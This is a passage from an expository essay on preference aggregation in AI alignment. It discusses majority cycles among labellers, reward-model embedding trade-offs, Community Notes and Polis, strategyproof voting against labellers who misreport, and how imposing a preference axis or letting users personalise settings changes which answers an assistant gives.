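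Liu and colleagues extend the result to labellers who favour some responses over others. Each response has a fixed weight, and a labeller builds her ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1 and there are 1,001 labellers, the probability of a cycle among the three is less than one in a billion. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses, m, grows. The weights must lie between two fixed limits, so when there are many responses, some have nearly equal weights, and votes between those are close to coin tosses. With many labellers, the cycles are therefore mostly among responses that are about equally popular.

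Both models give every possible ranking some chance of occurring, which rules out a shared axis. The theorem therefore describes labellers with no common structure, and real labellers may or may not have one. In elections and surveys, majority preferences form cycles far less often than they would if rankings were random.

Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It trains the assistant to give a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise votes. For users with the rankings abc, bca and cab, it gives each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that the method settles on a single response whenever there is a Condorcet winner. There is always one when an odd number of users share an axis, so everyone gets the median user's favourite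 answer.

### How finely a reward model distinguishes responses

A reward model does not score a text directly. It first converts the text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and computes the score from that, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens when the embedding becomes more detailed. They measure a model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts labellers' choices than a perfect predictor would, and show that it splits exactly into two parts:

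- Embedding loss arises because the embedding cannot tell some responses apart.
- Agreement cost arises because no set of scores can match the labellers' pooled preferences, even on the distinctions that the embedding does make.

In their example, two thirds of labellers prefer the first of three responses to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the first and third responses are identical to the model, so it predicts an even split between them. If the embedding keeps both features, all three responses are distinct, but the model still can't fit these preferences. To predict a two-thirds preference, it must score the preferred response higher by log 2, about 0.69. Around the cycle these differences would have to add up to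 2.08, but the differences between three numbers around a loop always add up to zero.

In either case, the model can do no better than predict an even split on every pair, so the excess loss is the same. That loss is all agreement cost with two features and all embedding loss with one, because the coarser embedding hides the cycle without resolving it.

Dong and colleagues conclude that embeddings of intermediate detail can be better than both the simplest and the most detailed ones. They tested this on people's ratings of jokes (the Jester data set), rankings of types of sushi, and judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). On all three, adding dimensions reduced embedding loss but raised agreement cost, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

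If a richer embedding preserves every distinction that a coarser one makes, any scores that were possible before are still possible, so the best achievable fit to the same data cannot get worse. Where the total rose again, training may not have fully fitted the scores, or the richer embeddings may not have preserved every distinction the coarser ones made.

A high agreement cost also doesn't prove that majorities cycle. The 100 users who want different lengths share an axis, and their majorities don't cycle. But scores that match their preferences for short over medium (51%) and medium over long (91%) would imply that 91% prefer short to long, when only 51% do.

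### What a test for a shared axis needs

Pooled pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine whether users share an axis. Suppose half of one population has the ranking abc and the other half has cba, while in a second population all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but the first is single-peaked on the axis a, b, c and the second is not single-peaked on any axis.

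Halpern and colleagues report that if each labeller makes only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly divided between strong opposite preferences. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons per labeller are enough to recover how common each type of preference is.

Two comparisons by the same person, a with b and b with c, can also test a proposed axis on three responses. If she prefers both a and c to b, her ranking does not fit an axis with b in the middle. Nobody in the first population gives these answers, but a third of the second does. If we have no axis in mind, we can ask each person which of the three responses is worst and see whether any response is rarely named. Some axis always fits at least two thirds of strict rankings of three options, so a fit of 70% would be weak evidence.

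Feedback data are seldom sufficient even for this test. It requires several comparisons by the same person of responses to the same prompt, with a record of who made them, but the data cover only a sparse set of comparisons. Testing for an axis that holds across prompts requires more, because the answers to two different questions are different alternatives. Researchers would have to place all the answers on one scale, such as length in words, and then check whether each person's preferences have a single peak on it.

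### Community Notes and maps of opinion

Some systems already estimate a line from people's ratings and use it to make decisions. On the social network X, users can write explanatory notes on posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, this Community Notes system models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall level + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant) + error

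The system selects a note if its estimated quality is above a threshold, which favours notes that appeal to people with opposing views. Suppose 70 raters are at −1, 30 are at +1, and the overall level and everyone's generosity are zero. Raters at −1 all give note A 1 and those at +1 all give it 0, while all 100 give note B 0.65. Note A then has a quality of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, and note B has a quality of 0.65 and no slant. With a threshold of 0.6, the system selects only note B, although note A has a higher average rating (0.7).

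When positions lie on one line, this model implies single-crossing preferences, apart from the random errors. This is because the gap between two notes' ratings changes at a constant rate along the line. A majority vote would therefore follow the median rater, who is at −1 and prefers note A. Community Notes instead follows an imaginary rater at position 0. The Stanford chapter likens this to finding a Condorcet winner across different groups, but in the example the system rejects the Condorcet winner.

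The result also depends on which point on the line counts as neutral, or zero, and estimating the line does not determine that point. If the designers place zero at the average rater, the two groups are at −0.6 and 1.4, the estimated quality of note A rises to 0.7, and the note passes the threshold.

On Polis, an online platform for public discussion, participants write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with each other's. The platform uses these votes to map the groups of opinion. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe ask whether a computer could place people on such a map from the text of their opinions. They used 11 data sets from Polis, from a similar platform called Remesh, and from surveys in which people rated AI-written statements.

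Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. One embedding model rated a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics as closer to a nearly identically worded statement of the opposite view than to a paraphrase of the same view. On 875 test cases of this kind, a widely used embedding model matched the right statements only 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues used the same model in some of their experiments, so their embeddings may have grouped responses more by wording than by who likes them.

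Blair and colleagues then used participants' votes on each topic to find the directions in the embedding that matter for agreement, and assumed that participants have Euclidean preferences along them. This raised the accuracy of predicting which of two statements a participant would rate higher from 65.2% to 77.6%. Accuracy improved as they added dimensions and levelled off at about 20, so a single line left out part of what divided people. A map with that many dimensions does not rule out majority cycles. Blair and colleagues consider such maps useful for making sense of a debate but advise against basing binding decisions on them.

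### Labellers who misreport

People who know that their feedback will shape a system may exaggerate it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for strategyproof ways of combining preferences. Instead of assuming an axis, they assume that each person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights that vary by person.

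They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when it works like a set of menus. Each person has a menu of possible system behaviours that depends only on what the others report, and the method always chooses her favourite from it. One such method takes a separate vote on every pair of responses the system will have to choose between. Nobody gains by voting against her own preference between two options, and she cannot exaggerate how strongly she feels. Another method picks a person at random and does what she wants.

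Voting on each pair does not remove cycles. Suppose the system will choose equally often between a and b, between b and c, and between c and a, and the users' rankings are abc, bca and cab. Voting then picks a from the first pair, b from the second and c from the third. Compared with a coin toss, a user with utility u gains half of u(a) − u(b) from the first vote, half of u(b) − u(c) from the second and half of u(c) − u(a) from the third. These gains add up to zero for every user, so on average voting leaves everyone exactly as well off as tossing coins.

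In practice a system also has to estimate people's preferences from noisy comparisons, which gives labellers another way to manipulate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and co-authors for this problem.

### Whoever picks the axis picks the outcome

A designer with no evidence of a shared axis can still impose one. Suppose three users share an assistant that must respond to a health question with a direct answer (a), an answer with a list of warnings (b) or a referral to a doctor (c). Their rankings are abc, bca and cab. The third user would rather see a doctor or get a direct answer than read through warnings.

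These rankings form a Condorcet cycle, so no axis fits all three. But the designer can choose an axis, replace any ranking that does not fit it with the nearest one that does, and adopt the median favourite.

| Axis | What the axis might measure | Ranking changed | Median favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | caution | cab to cba | b |
| b, c, a | how alarming the answer is | abc to acb | c |
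| c, a, b | length | bca to bac | a |

Each axis is a plausible way to order the answers, and each makes a different answer win. To fit the ballots to an axis, the system only has to swap two neighbouring answers on one ballot, and the user whose ballot it changes gets her last choice. If the system asks only for favourites, it doesn't have to change any ballot, because it never learns what anyone ranks last.

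Choosing the median favourite on the wrong axis can also reject a majority winner. Suppose that five users have the rankings abc, abc, bac, cab and cab. The direct answer, a, beats b by four votes to one and c by three to two. On the caution axis the favourites are a, a, b, c and c, so the median is b. All five rankings are single-peaked, but in order of length (c, a, b), and the median favourite on that axis is a.

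### The case for a slider

In some settings the order is clear. Suppose the teachers at a school have to agree on a word limit for its AI assistant's answers. Each teacher can report one number, and the school can adopt the median or use another of Moulin's rules. This is far less work than ranking sample answers. It is also predictable, because everyone can see what a higher limit does, and one teacher who changes her report can move the median no further than the next report on either side. If preferences over the limit are single-peaked, nobody gains by misreporting.

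That protection disappears if the axis does not fit. On the caution axis, the user with the ranking cab gets her last choice, b, when she honestly reports c. If she reports a instead, the three reports are a, b and a, so the median is a, which she prefers to b.

Two sliders, say for length and for caution, also require users' preferences to be separable. A teacher's preferences are not separable if she accepts warnings in a long answer but not in a short one. The Stanford chapter makes a similar point about training assistants to be both helpful and harmless, since a very helpful response may carry some risk.

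A slider also can't record concerns about anything other than the quality it adjusts. If a few pupils need answers in plainer language, they can't report that on a slider for length or caution, and the median would not move even if they chose an extreme value in protest. A free-text box or an "other" option would at least let them tell the school.

Imposing an axis may also influence users. Stanford gives the example of a smart pantry that sees someone choose Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers that she prefers them, although she may want healthier food and be giving in to what is there. Similarly, if an assistant offers answers that differ only in length, users can choose only between lengths, and their choices will seem to confirm that length is what they care about. In the Deliberative Polls, by contrast, participants moved towards a shared ordering after hearing competing arguments.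 To find out whether users see a question in terms of length, a designer has to offer them answers that also differ in other ways.

### When each user can decide

Aggregating preferences is often unnecessary. If the 100 users who disagree about length each set their own, 51 get short answers, 40 get medium ones and 9 get long ones. Any single length would deny at least 49 users their first choice. Personal settings also avoid cycles, because users with the rankings abc, bca and cab can each have their favourite.

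This works for what the Stanford chapter calls private preferences, which concern only a person's own experience. The chapter contrasts them with "nosy" preferences about what other people receive, such as not wanting an assistant to give anyone instructions for building a bomb or to disclose other people's personal data. Personal settings cannot settle these questions, because one person's setting is what another objects to. Sen's example of Lewd and Prude shows that respecting both private choices and nosy preferences can produce a cycle.

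Users also need a common decision when they share the output, as when an assistant writes one reply for a whole team. New users need a common default too, although a poor one does less harm if it is easy to change. Personalisation also has a drawback, because it requires collecting information about users. A setting that the user chooses herself requires much less information than a model that infers her preferences from everything she does.

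The health question could fall on either side. An adult who asks about her own headache can reasonably choose a direct answer without warnings. But if she asks how much medicine to give a child, the answer affects someone who did not choose the setting.
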